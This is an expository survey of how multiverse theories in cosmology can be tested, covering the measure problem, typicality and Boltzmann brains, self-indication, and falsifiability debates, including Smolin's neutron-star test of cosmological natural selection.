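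In Garriga and Vilenkin's formula, the density of observers at each Q is the prior multiplied by Q³, so a prior proportional to Q gives a density proportional to Q⁴. If the upper limit on Q is ten times our value, only about 1 in 100,000 observers would measure a Q as small as ours. Even if every factor of ten in Q contained equally many universes, only about 1 in 1,000 would.

Garriga and Vilenkin doubt that λ has a flat prior, because a smaller λ makes inflation last longer and so produces more volume. If universes count in proportion to this volume, the preference reverses to favor a smaller Q and becomes far stronger. In one simple model, a Q one-tenth of ours is very roughly e^900,000 times more probable. Physicists call an extreme preference in either direction a Q catastrophe.

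Physicists have proposed two repairs. Garriga and Vilenkin suggest that a second field, called a curvaton, produced the density variations, so Q no longer depends on how long inflation lasted. De Simone and colleagues point out that the scale-factor cutoff gives almost no extra weight to long inflation. This removes the exponential weighting toward small Q, but physicists still need to know the prior.

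The problem is still open. Sandora notes in a September 2025 paper in the series *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* that our Q lies near the middle of the range suitable for observers, from about 10^−6 to 10^−4. This favours theories in which each factor of ten in Q contains roughly the same number of observers. The prior would then have to fall roughly as 1/Q⁴ under Garriga and Vilenkin's formula. Sandora does not derive a prior from any specific theory, but suggests using this requirement to judge theories of the early universe.

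### Whether physicists choose measures to fit the data

Barnes and colleagues argue that agreement with the observed Λ is no reason to prefer the causal patch or diamond, because someone could design a measure that makes any chosen value of Λ almost certain. They also question what a measure describes, since two measures would give different predictions from the same facts even if a theory specified everything that happens in every universe. They conclude that a measure has to follow from the multiverse theory itself.

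De Simone and colleagues prefer to test measures against data. A measure applies to every observable quantity, so one that predicts Λ correctly can still be wrong about another. The proper-time cutoff predicts the wrong temperature for the sky, and measures that favour long inflation can predict the wrong Q. *4-volume cutoff measure of the multiverse* notes that the light-cone time cutoff overwhelmingly favours a negative Λ. A detection of negative curvature would count against measures that favour long inflation but would not rule out the scale-factor cutoff.

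These failures show that a given measure cannot be made to predict whatever we like, but they do little to support the measures that survive, because physicists have proposed dozens. If there were 40, each with a 20% chance of fitting Λ by luck, we would expect eight to fit. If the same odds applied to two further, independent quantities, we would expect only 0.3 measures to fit all three. A measure that passed several such tests would therefore deserve some confidence.

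Bousso makes a case of this kind for the causal diamond, which, according to Quanta Magazine, also explains why matter and Λ have similar densities today, why space is so flat and why there are comparable amounts of dark and ordinary matter. But astronomers already knew all these facts, and the first is closely related to the prediction for Λ, so explaining them does not amount to passing several independent tests.

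Nor did the failure of the proper-time cutoff count against the multiverse itself, since physicists changed the clock and kept eternal inflation.

### Whether there is any probability to find

Norton thinks the search for the right measure is a mistake, because nothing in eternal inflation justifies using probability to represent our uncertainty about which universe is ours. He compares the problem to a fair lottery with a ticket for every whole number. If the lottery is fair, renumbering the tickets should not change any chances. But we can renumber them so that the multiples of ten swap places with all the other numbers. The winning number must therefore be as likely to be a multiple of ten as not, and no ordinary probabilities behave like this.

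Norton concludes that we can still reason about such cases, using a weaker logic than probability. But this logic gives the same chance to nearly every way of distributing universes like and unlike ours, so it cannot help us decide whether eternal inflation is true. *Comparative infinite lottery logic* (2020) objects that Norton assigns each set of tickets a chance, instead of only comparing sets by how likely they are. Its own logic makes finer distinctions between tickets but does not appear more useful for testing a multiverse.

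A physicist could reply that universes, unlike lottery tickets, have places in spacetime, and that some orderings of them are more natural than others. This would answer Norton if physics determined a single ordering, but so far it has not. Ordering universes by the most natural clock also gives the worst prediction.

Some physicists have reached similar conclusions. *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?* (2012) lists conditions that any sensible measure should meet, including that an observer's probabilities should change over time only if the observer learns something. No measure meets all of these conditions in a toy model of eternal inflation. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (2012) argues that quantum theory assigns no probability to which universe we occupy, and that removing such probabilities might reduce or eliminate the measure problem.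 However, the weighting formula needs these probabilities.

Physicists still disagree about how serious the problem is. Janssen called it unsolved in June 2026. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) argues that eternal inflation makes inflation less predictive. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) is more optimistic, saying that most approaches lead to similar conclusions. In its model, every region ends up in the same vacuum, which makes the problem milder. For Λ, results from Barnes and colleagues show that the approaches can disagree completely.

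The problem would disappear if inflation were not eternal. *Breaking Eternal Inflation* (2025) argues that the usual case for eternal inflation confuses quantum uncertainty with real random fluctuations. Without a physical process that produces such fluctuations, nothing randomly pushes the field back up its slope. But theories in which quantum states spontaneously collapse provide real randomness, so inflation could be eternal if one of them is correct.

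Physicists would face a similar problem even with a single universe when they asked how probable its starting conditions were. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) compares two calculations of the probability that inflation happens. Supporters of inflation used a measure that gives a probability extremely close to 1, while sceptics used one that gives 1 in 10^85.

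## Whether we may assume that we are typical observers

Nearly every probability in the calculations so far depends on the typicality assumption. Under this assumption, if a reference class contains L observers, we should assign a probability of 1/L to being each one of them.

Friederich (2017), in *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology*, borrows an example from Bostrom. A dungeon has 100 cells with one prisoner in each. The outsides of 90 cells are blue and the other 10 are red, but the prisoners cannot see the colour of their own cells. Each prisoner should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell. Suppose they were all 95% confident instead, and each paid 95p for a ticket worth £1 if their cell is blue. Together they would pay £95 and win £90.

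The reference class in the dungeon is clearly the 100 prisoners, but in a multiverse it might include every conscious being, only beings who do science, or only those whose evidence matches ours. Anyone who uses stars or galaxies as a proxy for observers has already chosen a reference class.

### The inhabitants of Jupiter

The physicists Hartle and Srednicki argue in *Are We Typical?* (2007) that assuming that we are typical observers can lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose one theory of biology implies that a trillion intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere, and another implies that none do. Nobody has looked, and the two theories seem equally plausible.

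If the reference class includes the Jovians, we are very unusual under the first theory. Given the 2007 human population of 6.57 billion, the probability of being human is about 0.65% under the first theory and 100% under the second. The probability that Jovians exist therefore falls from 50% to about 0.65%, even though no one has sent a probe to check.

Hartle and Srednicki call the mistake the selection fallacy. The factor of 0.65% would be correct if someone had picked an intelligent being at random from the whole solar system and found a human, but nobody did this. Beings on Earth noticed that they exist and called themselves human. If noticing this were a random draw, Hartle and Srednicki, who are both human, could count it twice and square the factor.

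On their view, we should test a theory only by the probability it gives to our data. We have counted the humans but not the Jovians, so the number of Jovians makes no difference. In a large universe, our data amount to the fact that someone, somewhere, has exactly these observations. Anyone who prefers theories that make us typical may give them a higher prior probability, but should say so.

### Page's defence of typicality

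In *Typicality Defended*, the physicist Don Page (2007) agrees that no random process selected us, but thinks we should still calculate as if one had. His argument concerns what a likelihood is. "Someone observes red" and "someone observes blue" can both be true, so their probabilities can add up to as much as 2, whereas "we observe red" and "we observe blue" exclude each other, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

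A model from Hartle and Srednicki shows where the two sides disagree. A universe goes through 1,000 cycles, each either red or blue. In each cycle, observers exist with probability p, whatever its colour. In one theory, all the cycles are red. In another, one is red and 999 are blue. We observe that our cycle is red.

If R is the number of red cycles, Hartle and Srednicki's likelihood is the probability that at least one red cycle has observers:

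1 − (1 − p)^R.

If we are instead typical of all the observers in the universe, the likelihood is the probability that there are any observers at all, multiplied by the fraction of cycles that are red:

(R/1,000) × [1 − (1 − p)^1,000].

The table gives the Bayes factor in favour of the theory that every cycle is red:

| Chance that a cycle has observers | Hartle and Srednicki's rule | Typical of all observers |
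|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 1 | 1,000 |

The rules agree when we are probably the only observers. When every cycle has observers, Hartle and Srednicki's rule implies that seeing red is no evidence, even though on one of the theories observers in 999 out of 1,000 cycles see blue.

This is hard to accept. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) points out that their likelihood cannot be the probability that "we exist and observe red", which is how they describe it, because the values the formula gives for red and blue can add up to more than 1.

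The rule also causes trouble for ordinary experiments. Suppose one theory makes a laboratory result certain and another gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. If we run the experiment once and get the result, the Bayes factor should be 1,000. But if 10,000 similar laboratories exist elsewhere in the universe, at least one of them almost certainly gets the result on either theory, so by Hartle and Srednicki's rule the factor is about 1. *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* concludes that their rule would end experimental science. Under the rule, even building a second laboratory would make the results of the first less conclusive.

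In a later paper, *Science in a Very Large Universe*, Srednicki and Hartle (2009) accept that the analysis of every laboratory experiment implicitly assumes some kind of typicality. They still regard typicality as an assumption that could be wrong.

Page is therefore right that we need some typicality assumption, but this does not determine how wide the reference class should be. Page would include all conscious perceptions everywhere, which brings back the penalty for Jovians. Page accepts such penalties and adds that a theory with a high enough prior probability can survive them. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) argues that anyone can check their own typicality in a few minutes by comparing their personal data with the world population. But this only compares people with other people, so it cannot show that humans are typical of a class that includes Jovians. For that, the paper relies on a thought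 experiment.

### Testing a theory and a typicality assumption together

Srednicki and Hartle propose testing each theory together with an assumption about how typical we are, and they call the pair a framework. The assumption is expressed as a probability distribution over the observers we might be. They call it the xerographic distribution, because a very large universe may contain exact copies of us. We assume that we are typical if we choose a uniform distribution, and atypical if we choose any other.

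Azhar (2018), in *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology*, compares such pairs in a universe with only three cycles. We again observe red. If each cycle has a 50% chance of containing observers, three of the pairs give these likelihoods:

| Theory | Assumption about us | Likelihood of our data |
|---|---|---|
| One cycle is red | Typical of observers who see red | 0.50 |
| Two cycles are red | Typical of all observers | 0.58 |
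| The first two cycles are red | Typical of observers in the first two cycles | 0.75 |

Azhar counts only the first assumption as the principle of mediocrity, and concludes that this principle does not always give the highest likelihood. However, the theory in the last row would also score 0.75 if we paired it with the assumption in the first row. That theory scores highest because it has more red cycles, so the comparison does not show that we are atypical.

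Azhar also proves that, for any fixed theory in this model, no other assumption gives our data a higher likelihood than assuming we are typical of the observers who share our data. This is weak support for that assumption, because everyone in that class sees red by definition. The assumption therefore can't lower the likelihood, and the calculation reduces to Hartle and Srednicki's original rule.

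A further difficulty is that different pairs can make the same prediction. Azhar (2016), in *Spectra of conditionalization and typicality in the multiverse*, considers how many kinds of particle make up most of the dark matter. For some simple distributions of the densities, the answers are as follows:

| What we take as given | If we are typical | If we are atypical |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One dominant kind | Possibly several kinds |
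| The total amount of dark matter | All kinds contribute equally | Possibly one dominant kind |

If astronomers found that one kind dominates, the discovery would fit both the top-left and bottom-right pairs in the table. We would have to choose between them by how plausible each pair was beforehand. A physicist could also rescue a failed theory by deciding that we are atypical, but without an independent reason this is no better than choosing the observer weight after the measurement.

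Friederich objects that observations cannot test a typicality assumption, because there is no fact about the probability of our being one observer or another. A coin, by contrast, has a real bias that we can discover by tossing it. A prisoner who learns that her cell is blue should rule out the 10 red cells and give each of the others a probability of 1/90. Srednicki and Hartle's method would instead let her keep some confidence in a distribution that allows her cell to be red, even though she knows it is blue.

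Friederich proposes that the reference class should contain exactly those observers we could be, given our background information. We know that we are human, so the class excludes Jovians and the penalty disappears.

To test a prediction for Λ, we have to leave our measurement of Λ out of the background information. Otherwise everyone in the reference class would measure our value, and the theory would predict nothing. Friederich admits that probably no single way of deciding what else to leave out is best. Still, the rule explains why we may compare ourselves with observers who measure a different Λ without also comparing ourselves with every creature on Jupiter.

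### Observers produced by random fluctuation

The assumption that we are typical matters most for theories in which nearly all observers are Boltzmann brains. These observers form from the random motion of particles, have false memories, and usually vanish almost at once.

The idea goes back to the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested in the 1890s that the universe as a whole might be in a dead, uniform state, and that we live in a region that has randomly become orderly. In 1931, Arthur Eddington pointed out the flaw. Small fluctuations are far more common than large ones, and a single brain is a much smaller fluctuation than a galaxy, so an observer produced by a fluctuation should expect to find almost no order beyond what an observer needs.

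*Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll 2017) estimates how often such brains form. The probability of a fluctuation that lowers entropy by ΔS is proportional to e^(−ΔS). If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating as it does now, only extremely cold radiation will remain in the far future. Making even a gram of brain from that radiation would lower the entropy by about 10^66, so brains would form at a rate of roughly e^(−10^66).

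This rate is so low that a universe that ended today would contain essentially no Boltzmann brains. But if the universe lasts much longer than 10^(10^66) years, they will vastly outnumber ordinary observers. Carroll estimates that there are at most about 10^124 ordinary observers in the region we can see. In an eternally inflating multiverse, the ratio also depends on the measure.

Shimon (2025), in *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality*, notes that the Boltzmann brain problem arises even without a multiverse, because standard cosmology predicts that our universe will expand forever. Carroll argues that a positive cosmological constant may not be enough to produce the brains. Space might settle into a quantum state in which nothing fluctuates, or vacuum decay might destroy it before they form. Shimon's solution is to describe the universe as static, with particles that grow heavier,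 which makes brains much harder to produce. But Shimon says that this description and the usual one are indistinguishable in practice, and changing the description should not change the number of brains.

### Two reasons to reject theories dominated by Boltzmann brains

Most cosmologists reject any theory in which Boltzmann brains dominate. Some reject it because it makes our observations atypical, and others because it undermines its own evidence. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a theory predicts 10^9 ordinary observers and 10^18 Boltzmann brains. Nearly all the brains have chaotic experiences, but one in a million (10^12 in total) has experiences just like ours.

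The first argument uses all the observers. Only about one in a million has orderly experiences, so the theory gives our experiences a likelihood of about one in a million. A theory without Boltzmann brains gives them a likelihood close to 1, so we should strongly prefer it. Page (2017) argues in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* that ordinary Bayesian reasoning of this kind is enough to rule out theories with Boltzmann brains.

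The second argument uses only the observers whose experiences match ours. Of these, 99.9% are Boltzmann brains. If we believed the theory, we should therefore be 99.9% confident that our memories are false, including our memories of the measurements and calculations that led us to it. Carroll calls such a theory cognitively unstable, because it cannot be both true and justifiably believed. Looking through a telescope a second time and finding the sky unchanged would not help, because on this theory most people who remember doing so are also fluctuations.

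Carroll prefers the second argument because the first relies on a wide reference class, as the argument against Jovians does. The second needs only the much weaker assumption that we could be any of the observers who share our data. It also proves less, since Carroll concedes that we might be fluctuations and recommends giving such theories a prior probability of zero or nearly zero. This is a decision about what we can reasonably believe, whereas Page's argument treats our orderly experiences as evidence that the theory is false. Page finds it disturbing to need a special principle for this one case.

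Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, identify a similar circularity but conclude that the standard argument gives us no good reason to think we are Boltzmann brains. We learned the laws of physics from records of the past, so an argument that uses those laws to show that the records are false contradicts itself.

Srednicki and Hartle would keep the theory and assume that we are atypical, by giving zero probability to our being observers who live long after the Big Bang. This framework predicts that the world will stay orderly, and each day that it does supports the framework. Carroll considers this cheating, because the observers themselves cannot check the assumption. Friederich's rule would not permit it either, since our experiences do not rule out our being Boltzmann brains.

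One position in *Realism about the external world* (2026) is that we are states of information that both ordinary observers and Boltzmann brains can embody, rather than observers of either kind. On this view, the useful question is what we should expect to experience next.

### Self-sampling and self-indication

So far, the typicality assumption has told us how to divide our confidence among the observers in one theory. We also need to know whether a theory becomes more probable simply because it contains more observers. The two main rules for reasoning about one's own place in the world disagree about this:

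- The self-sampling assumption says that we should reason as if we were a random draw from all the observers in our reference class who actually exist.
- The self-indication assumption says that we should reason as if we were a random draw from all possible observers. This multiplies the prior probability of each theory by the number of observers it contains.

Garriga and Vilenkin use self-indication to answer Hartle and Srednicki. The theory with Jovians has about 153 times as many observers as the theory without them, so its prior probability rises by a factor of 153. But the probability of being human given that theory is lower by the same factor. The two effects cancel, so the probability that Jovians exist stays at 50%.

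The cancellation is general, because multiplying the number of observers by the fraction who measure our value gives the number who measure our value. Under self-indication, the odds between theories therefore depend on how many observers like us each theory contains, and other observers don't affect them.

The choice between self-sampling and self-indication changes how we test a multiverse. Suppose two theories each contain 100 observers who measure our value of some constant. The first contains no others, and the second contains 9,900 who measure something else. Self-sampling favours the first theory by 100 to 1, because we would be atypical in the second. Self-indication favours neither. As Carroll notes, self-indication would also cancel the argument that Boltzmann brains make our observations atypical.

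Bostrom's objection to self-indication is the story of the presumptuous philosopher. In a version with invented numbers, physicists have narrowed the options to two theories that explain everything equally well. One implies that the universe contains 10^12 observers and the other that it contains 10^24. The physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because self-indication already favours the larger universe by 10^12 to 1. If they run the experiment anyway and it favours the smaller universe by a million to one, the philosopher will still favour the larger by a million to one.

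A multiverse could gain an even bigger advantage, since it may contain infinitely many observers. Self-indication would then favour it over any finite universe so strongly that no measurement could change the conclusion. Garriga and Vilenkin themselves describe the assumption as somewhat controversial.

Self-sampling can be presumptuous too, as the Jupiter case shows, but a narrower reference class removes that problem. Self-indication favours hypotheses with larger populations whichever reference class we choose, as long as the extra observers belong to it.

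### Conditioning on everything we know

The statistician Radford Neal proposed an alternative called full non-indexical conditioning, which uses all the information we have, including every memory and perception. In Carroll's version, we then treat ourselves as equally likely to be any of the observers who have exactly that information. Jovians do not share our memories, so we exclude them. Boltzmann brains with our memories remain, so the theories that predict them are still self-undermining.

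Carroll recommends this approach as a way to avoid the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion, but whether it does so depends on how we compare theories. Suppose we judge each theory by the probability that at least one observer has exactly our memories, and that any given observer has them with probability 10^−30. In the philosopher's story, the universes have 10^12 and 10^24 observers, so the probabilities that at least one observer has our memories are about 10^−18 and 10^−6. This comparison favours the larger universe by 10^12 to 1, the same odds the philosopher gave.

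The preference disappears only when both universes are enormous. With 10^40 and 10^50 observers, someone almost certainly has our memories in either case, so the Bayes factor is 1. But for the same reason, we could learn almost nothing from our data about which theory is true, which is the problem Page found in Hartle and Srednicki's rule.

### The inverse gambler's fallacy

The argument that our existence is evidence for a multiverse, which came up earlier for Λ, faces a well-known objection. In 1987, the philosopher Ian Hacking compared some arguments for a succession of universes to a mistake about dice. In 2000, Roger White extended the objection to universes that exist side by side.

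Suppose you walk into a room just as someone rolls a double six. The roll is no evidence that they have been rolling for a long time. The probability that this roll is a double six is 1/36 whether it is the first or the hundredth, so the Bayes factor is 1. Hacking used the term "inverse gambler's fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that there were probably many earlier rolls because a double six is rare.

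A large number of rolls does make it more probable that some roll is a double six. For 100 rolls, the probability is

1 − (35/36)^100 = 0.94,

compared with 0.028 for a single roll. If you knew only that a double six had occurred at some point, the factor would be about 34 in favour of 100 rolls. But you know something more specific, that this roll was a double six. In the same way, White argues, we know that this universe permits life, and the existence of other universes does not make that any more probable.

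John Leslie replied to Hacking that the analogy leaves out the observer selection effect. You could have walked in on any roll, but we could not have observed a universe without life. Suppose instead that you are asleep and someone will wake you as soon as a double six comes up. Waking then favors many rolls by the same factor of 34.

White answers that this gets our situation wrong. You would wake if any of the rolls were a double six. It does not follow that we would have existed if some other universe had permitted life. A better comparison has a separate sleeper for each roll, who wakes only if that particular roll is a double six. You wake up. How strongly this favours 100 rolls over one depends on how you treat your own existence:

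| Assumption | Factor in favour of 100 rolls |
|---|---|
| You were certain to be the sleeper for this roll | 1 |
| Someone woke, and you are a random draw from those who did | 34 |
| You are a random draw from all possible people who wake (self-indication) | 100 |

White's objection is correct on the first assumption. The usual reply is that we can pick out "this universe" only as the one we are in. The visitor can point to a roll before seeing how it lands, but nobody could have pointed to our universe before it had observers and wondered whether it would permit life. This makes the first assumption less natural for universes than for dice. The reply does not settle which of the other two assumptions to use, and self-indication faces the presumptuous philosopher problem.

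Baxter (2026), in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, makes the kind of argument that White criticises, but applies it mainly to the branches of many-worlds quantum mechanics. Baxter takes the evidence to be that reality contains some history with life, not that it contains our exact history. If histories with life are extremely rare, this evidence favours a reality with many histories over one with a single history. This is like knowing only that some roll was a double six. Baxter accepts that the argument fails if life is common, or if we should take the existence of life for granted from the start.

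If White is right, we lose the argument that the existence of galaxies and observers enormously favours a multiverse over a single universe with a random Λ, but we can still test one multiverse theory against another. Suppose the dice may be red or green. On one theory, 90% of double sixes come from red dice, and on another, only 1% do. The number of rolls and the frequency of double sixes are the same on both. If you wake and see red dice, this favours the first theory by 90 to 1 on every assumption in the table.

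In the same way, if a multiverse theory implies that only 1 in 1,000 observers would measure a Λ as low as ours, our measurement can count heavily against that theory and in favour of a rival in which such values are common. This inference requires us to be typical of the observers who measure different values of Λ, but it doesn't require our existence to be evidence for anything. It would therefore fail under Hartle and Srednicki's original rule. Under self-indication, it works as long as the first theory doesn't make up for the low fraction by having more observers in total.

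## Whether this counts as scientific testing

Data can count against a particular multiverse model because it includes a specific ensemble prior, measure, observer weight and typicality assumption, all of which the bare claim that some multiverse exists leaves open.

For example, if the calculation that gives our value of Λ a 0.5% chance is right, physicists have good reason to drop the flat-prior model behind it. But they can change the prior or the measure and still believe in other universes.

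The bare claim that a multiverse exists can still lose support gradually. Suppose someone gives it a probability of 50%, divided equally among ten models, and gives the other 50% to a single-universe theory. If data rule out one model and are equally probable under all the remaining theories, the probability of a multiverse falls only to 47%. If data rule out nine, it falls to 9%. Inventing new models afterwards does not restore the lost probability, unless the person had reserved some for models nobody had thought of yet. Physicists rarely say how they would divide the probability, so nobody can say how much each failed model should lower the probability of a multiverse.

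### Popper's criterion

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in the 1930s that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. He called this property falsifiability. Popper was thinking of theories such as Freud's psychoanalysis, whose supporters could explain anything a patient did.

Smolin defends falsifiability because it lets a scientific community use evidence to settle disagreements among experts. A failed prediction can show that a theory is false, although a successful one does not show that it is true. If nothing could count against a theory, experts may split permanently into believers and unbelievers.

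Ellis and Silk (2014), in *Defend the integrity of physics*, argue that a theory is not scientific if no evidence would persuade its supporters to abandon it, and they apply this criterion to the multiverse. Supporters say that the multiverse explains why Λ is small. Ellis and Silk object that supporters could say this whatever astronomers observed, since every combination of constants would exist somewhere. Other theories could also explain why Λ is not huge, such as unimodular gravity, a modified version of Einstein's theory.

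Ellis and Silk accept that some versions of the multiverse can be tested. They write that the physicist Leonard Susskind's version would fail if space turned out to have negative curvature, but that this finding would prove nothing about the many other versions. They seem to have the sign reversed, since positive curvature is the usual problem for bubble universes.

Their objection works against the bare claim but not against a fully stated model. Martel and colleagues said in advance how small Λ would have to be for them to give up their explanation. If astronomers had found a value that small, Martel and colleagues could not have defended the explanation by replying that some observer was bound to find it, because their model also gives the small fraction of observers who would.

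### Smolin's conditions for a testable multiverse

Smolin argues that no observation could contradict a multiverse theory that combines two claims: that a vast number of universes with different constants exist, and that their constants are random, with ours being rare. Smolin reasons that some universe will have whatever properties we find, and that since we already expect ours to be improbable, even a statistical prediction is impossible. This objection does not apply to every multiverse theory.

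The last step is too quick. Universes like ours can be rare among all universes and still be common among those with observers, and the weighting formula concerns only the second group. However, the formula needs the typicality assumption, which Smolin considers unreliable. Smolin therefore asks for a property of a different kind:

- Nearly every universe with life in the proposed multiverse has the property.
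- Neither the known laws of physics nor the needs of life require it, so it would be rare among habitable universes with random constants.
- A feasible experiment could show that our universe lacks it.

Smolin thinks eternal inflation cannot supply such a property for the familiar constants. It creates universes at energies so high that a quantity such as the electron's mass makes almost no difference. Nothing in the process would favour one mass over another, so the masses should be random.

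Smolin's own proposal, cosmological natural selection, is also a multiverse theory. Under this theory, the matter inside a black hole rebounds to form a new universe, whose constants differ slightly from those of its parent. Universes that make more black holes have more descendants, and small advantages compound. If one kind of universe makes 11 black holes for every 10 that another kind makes, its descendants outnumber the other's by about 14,000 to 1 after 100 generations. Eventually nearly all universes should have constants close to a local peak in black hole production. Almost any small change to our constants should therefore reduce the number of black holes.

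This would explain why carbon and oxygen are stable, since both help cool the gas clouds in which massive stars form. But life also needs carbon and oxygen, so Smolin does not count this as a test. A better test involves the strange quark, a particle whose mass has little effect on chemistry or star formation.

The core of a collapsing massive star becomes a neutron star if its mass is below a certain limit and a black hole if it is above. Hans Bethe and Gerald Brown calculated that if the strange quark is light enough, particles called kaons collect inside neutron stars and reduce the limit to about 1.5 times the mass of the Sun. In conventional theories, the limit is 2.5 to 3 solar masses. A lower limit produces more black holes, so cosmological natural selection implies that the strange quark is light and the limit is low.

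### The heaviest neutron stars

Smolin first put the upper limit on neutron star mass at 1.5 solar masses, in *Cosmology as a Problem in Critical Phenomena*, and wrote that a single heavier neutron star would be strong evidence against the theory. *The status of cosmological natural selection* (2006) gives the limit as 1.6. Smolin set a higher threshold for refuting the theory, which *Using neutron stars and primordial black holes to test theories* (1997) gives as 2.5 solar masses. Brown, Lee and Rho (2008), in *Kaon Condensation, Black Holes and Cosmological Natural Selection*, thought that a neutron star of about 2 solar masses would be enough to put the theory in serious doubt.

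By 2012, astronomers had measured a neutron star of 1.97 solar masses. In *A perspective on the landscape problem* (2012), Smolin raised the predicted limit to 2 solar masses because newer calculations showed that neutron stars containing kaons might be that heavy. He added that a star of about 2.4 solar masses, if confirmed, would be inconsistent with the prediction.

Romani, Beleznay and colleagues (2025), in *PSR J0952-0607*, list the best current measurements and add a new one, the last in this table:

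| Neutron star | Mass (Sun = 1) | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| J0348+0432 | 1.81 ± 0.04 | Radio timing |
| J1614−2230 | 1.94 ± 0.01 | Radio timing |
| J0740+6620 | 2.08 ± 0.07 | Radio timing |
| J0952−0607 | 2.35 ± 0.11 | Visible light from its companion star |

The original prediction has failed, because J1614−2230 alone exceeds 1.6 solar masses by about 24 times the measurement error. The revised limit of 2 is doubtful but may survive. From all the heavy neutron stars together, Romani and colleagues conclude at 3σ that the true limit is at least 2.12. The radio measurements alone, which they say a cautious theorist should use, give a minimum of only 1.93.

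Caution is justified because estimates of neutron star masses can change. Astronomers once put J0348+0432 at 2.01 solar masses, relying partly on visible light from its companion, but radio timing later reduced the estimate to 1.81. *Sensitivity of the Neutron Star Equation of State Inferences* (2026) leaves out another heavy neutron star because its estimated mass depends too much on how astronomers model the system, although the paper keeps J0952−0607.

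The theory still has defenders after its prediction arguably failed, much like the multiverse models Smolin criticises. *Cosmology of self-replicating universes in black holes* (2024) concedes that, taken at face value, Smolin's original tests have arguably refuted the theory, but rejects the tests. It compares universes to kestrels. When biologists added eggs to kestrels' nests or removed them, the birds had fewer grandchildren in both cases. A change that gives a universe more black holes might similarly leave it with fewer descendants in the long run. The paper proposes testing instead for a connection between black holes and the entropy that stars produce, through dark matter that turns old stars into black holes.

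This may be true, but it removes what made the theory easy to test. Smolin's prediction was about the number of black holes in our universe, which depends on physics we can study, whereas nobody can count a universe's distant descendants. In 2004, Smolin had warned that sceptics could rescue the theory with a special assumption about the strange quark, but said that science normally rejects a theory that needs such a fix. By that standard, the version Smolin proposed in the 1990s was testable and is probably false.

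### Carroll's defence of the multiverse as ordinary science

Carroll (2018), in *Beyond Falsifiability*, argues that scientists have never judged theories by falsifiability alone. A theory identical to Einstein's except that gravity becomes repulsive in 2100 fits the evidence equally well and is just as falsifiable, but no sensible physicist takes it seriously. Scientists also consider whether a theory is simple, consistent with other theories and broad in scope. Carroll treats these considerations as part of a theory's prior probability, which the evidence then raises or lowers.

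Carroll thinks falsifiability captures two real requirements. A theory should be definite, and its purpose should be to account for what we observe. The multiverse hypothesis meets the first requirement, because the claim that distant regions have different constants is true or false even if we can never observe those regions. Popper objected to psychoanalysis, by contrast, because it didn't rule anything out.

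Some versions can even be falsified for some parameter values, as the searches for bubble collisions showed. Carroll thinks it would be strange for a theory to be scientific if bubbles form fast and unscientific if they form slowly. In theories of changing dark energy, the change could likewise always be too slow to detect, yet nobody calls those theories unscientific.

Smolin objects to predictions of this kind because finding a signal would confirm the theory, but finding nothing would leave its supporters just as confident. If a signal would raise a theory's probability, failing to find one must lower it, so its supporters should become less confident. But the drop can be tiny, as it is for most versions of eternal inflation, so Smolin's practical worry remains.

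Carroll's main example is the discovery that Λ is positive. Before 1998, physicists had four explanations for why Λ is so small: some mechanism makes it exactly zero, some mechanism makes it small but not zero, it is small by pure chance, or it varies across a multiverse and observers find small values. Few physicists believed in pure chance, and many favoured the first explanation. The discovery ruled out the first, which made the others, including the multiverse, more probable.

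This reasoning is correct, but how far it favours the multiverse depends on the second explanation, which nobody has worked out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior probabilities were 60% for zero, 20% for an unknown mechanism and 20% for the multiverse, and that the multiverse gave a value of roughly the size found a likelihood of 0.3. The result depends on the likelihood under the unknown mechanism:

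| Likelihood under the unknown mechanism | Probability of the multiverse after 1998 |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 91% |
| 0.3 | 50% |
| 1 | 23% |

All three figures are higher than 20%, as Carroll says they should be. But without a definite theory of the mechanism, we cannot tell which row applies.

Carroll also argues that physicists cannot avoid taking a view. If Λ varies from place to place, they are wasting their time looking for a law that fixes it, and if there is no multiverse, they have more reason to look. So the question affects their work even if they can never answer it directly. This is a good reason to consider the hypothesis, but it is not evidence that it is true.

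In a blog post also called *Beyond Falsifiability*, Carroll replied to Ellis and Silk that nobody thinks elegance can replace testing. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Carroll concedes that even after another century of progress, our confidence in the multiverse could still be between 0.2 and 0.8. Smolin fears this kind of lasting disagreement, but Carroll thinks the question shouldn't be excluded just because the answer is hard to find.

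### Support without direct tests

The philosopher Richard Dawid has tried to explain why many physicists trust string theory although no experiment has confirmed it. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, describes three arguments:

- **No alternatives:** physicists have searched hard for another theory that solves the same problem and have not found one.
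- **Unexpected explanations:** the theory also turns out to explain things that it was not designed to explain.
- **Past success:** earlier theories in the same field that met similar conditions later passed experimental tests.

Each argument starts from an observation about how research has gone, not from data that the theory predicts. Dawid argues that all three observations are evidence that few alternative theories are possible. If there are few, physicists are more likely to have found one that works.

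The strength of the no-alternatives argument depends heavily on how confident we already were that a theory has few alternatives. Suppose the theory has a 50% chance of working if there are few alternatives and a 5% chance if there are many, and that a long search for alternatives had an 80% chance of failing if there are few and a 40% chance if there are many. If we began 30% confident that there are few, the failed search raises the theory's probability from about 19% to 26%. If we began only 5% confident, it rises from about 7% to 9%. According to *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023), Dawid has answered that in a successful research field we may plausibly assume priors high enough to make the argument significant.

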